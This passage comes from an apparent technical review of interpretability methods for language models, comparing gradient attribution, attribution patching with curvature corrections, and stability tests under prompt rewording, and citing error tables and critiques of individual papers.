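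Atad and colleagues' method needs so much memory that they limited their experiments to models of about a billion parameters. They masked up to 30% of the tokens in IMDb reviews, starting with the tokens each method scored highest. Masking the tokens chosen by the best version of their method changed BERT's final vectors much more (0.158) than masking those chosen by any of eight attention-based alternatives (less than 0.09). On generative models such as Pythia-1B, their method came first or second, but they describe these results as less clear-cut.

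They also prove a bound on the error in the predicted output when someone applies the map for one input to a slightly different one. The bound doesn't limit how much the map itself would change if recalculated for the new input, and the main experiments don't measure that change either.

*Jacobian Scopes* also tested the faithfulness of gradient attributions on six language models by removing tokens. Two variants of its own method beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

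### Attribution patching

Researchers also use gradients to find which internal parts of a large model produce a behaviour. The standard experiment, activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in one controlled way. For example, a model should complete the first prompt, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", with "Mary", while the second prompt swaps a name so that the right answer changes. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, replaces the output of one attention head with that head's output on the second prompt, and records how much the score for "Mary" changes.

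This takes a separate run for every head or neuron. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

Here M is the score, a is the internal activation and δ is the difference between its two values. This is the same straight-line approximation as in gradient attribution. Its error is about ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives that also make gradient heatmaps change.

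*AtP* (2024) explains that the estimate can fail badly when a softmax is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens whose attention scores differ by 6. The first token has a weight of 0.998, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score difference is only 0.0025. If the replacement changes the difference to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the linear estimate is a fall of only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. *AtP* therefore recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow.

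*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with the effects of real replacements for individual connections between model parts. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in models with up to nine billion parameters and found that most of it comes from the layers after the replaced part. A correction that used only a neuron's own curvature made the estimates far worse. They instead calculated ½ δᵀHδ for the whole network and added it to the estimate, either in one step or in five shorter steps from a to a + δ. The table gives the average error for the five parts with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

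| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger numbers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Attribution patching's error depends more on the task than on the model's size, and it can be large enough to hide important parts of the model. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its real effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

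The correction hardly helped with facts. On Gemma-2-2B, the five-step correction and a ten-step version of integrated gradients both still had an error of about 41%. Curvature may not be the whole explanation, because adding up slopes over enough steps must eventually give the real effect. Since two different methods had about the same error, the estimate and the real replacement may have differed in some other way.

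Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the warnings were false alarms. Checking the flagged parts with real replacements would show which warnings were correct.

### Rewording tests on models with billions of parameters

No published test appears to reword prompts for a model of several billion parameters, keep the answer fixed, and measure how much plain gradients, integrated gradients or raw attention change. Despite its title, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) tested a DistilBERT trained on SST-2. It found integrated gradients more stable than SHAP, but compared their stability mostly by eye.

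The nearest thing to such a test comes from Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. HETA gives token i the score

M_i × (0.5 S_i + 0.5 I_i)

M_i is a version of attention rollout that accounts for the value vectors, S_i measures the second derivatives for the token's embedding, and I_i measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the token is masked. To test stability, Pramanik and colleagues rewrote active sentences as passive ones, or the reverse, matched the tokens and calculated Spearman's rank correlation.

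| Scores | Correlation after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Attention part alone | 0.72 |
| Second derivatives alone | 0.54 |
| Masking alone | 0.70 |
| All three combined | 0.91 |

The paper's descriptions differ on whether the model was Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, or GPT-J, with six billion. Integrated gradients and attention rollout appear only in a bar chart, where both are less stable than HETA. If the figures are right, attention and masking were about equally stable, and second derivatives were less stable.

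There are good reasons to doubt the figures. Pramanik and colleagues describe no check that the model's prediction stayed the same. Turning "the dog chased the cat" into "the cat was chased by the dog" also adds "was" and "by", which have no counterpart in the original. Another of the paper's measures sums shares of a total of 1, so it cannot exceed 1, yet the reported values for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10. The running times are also implausible. Masking each of 2,048 tokens in turn should take at least half a minute per text on the chip they used, even with their smallest model, but they report 1.2 seconds for the whole method.

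*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) traces how information flows inside the model from the prompt to the answer for several versions of each question. It separates features whose activation stays steady across versions from those whose activation varies. A feature can be equally active in two versions and still contribute differently to the answer, so steady activation doesn't guarantee a steady attribution.

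In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied attribution patching in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used its scores to select a circuit, the set of connections that seems to produce a behaviour, then repeated the process with resampled prompts, paraphrased prompts and other changes. Nearly every kind of change led to substantially different circuits.

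They also made the real replacements for every connection in GPT-2 small on the name task. The effect of the same connection still varied widely between prompts of the same type. Better gradient estimates would not remove this variation, because the model itself uses its connections differently for different prompts.
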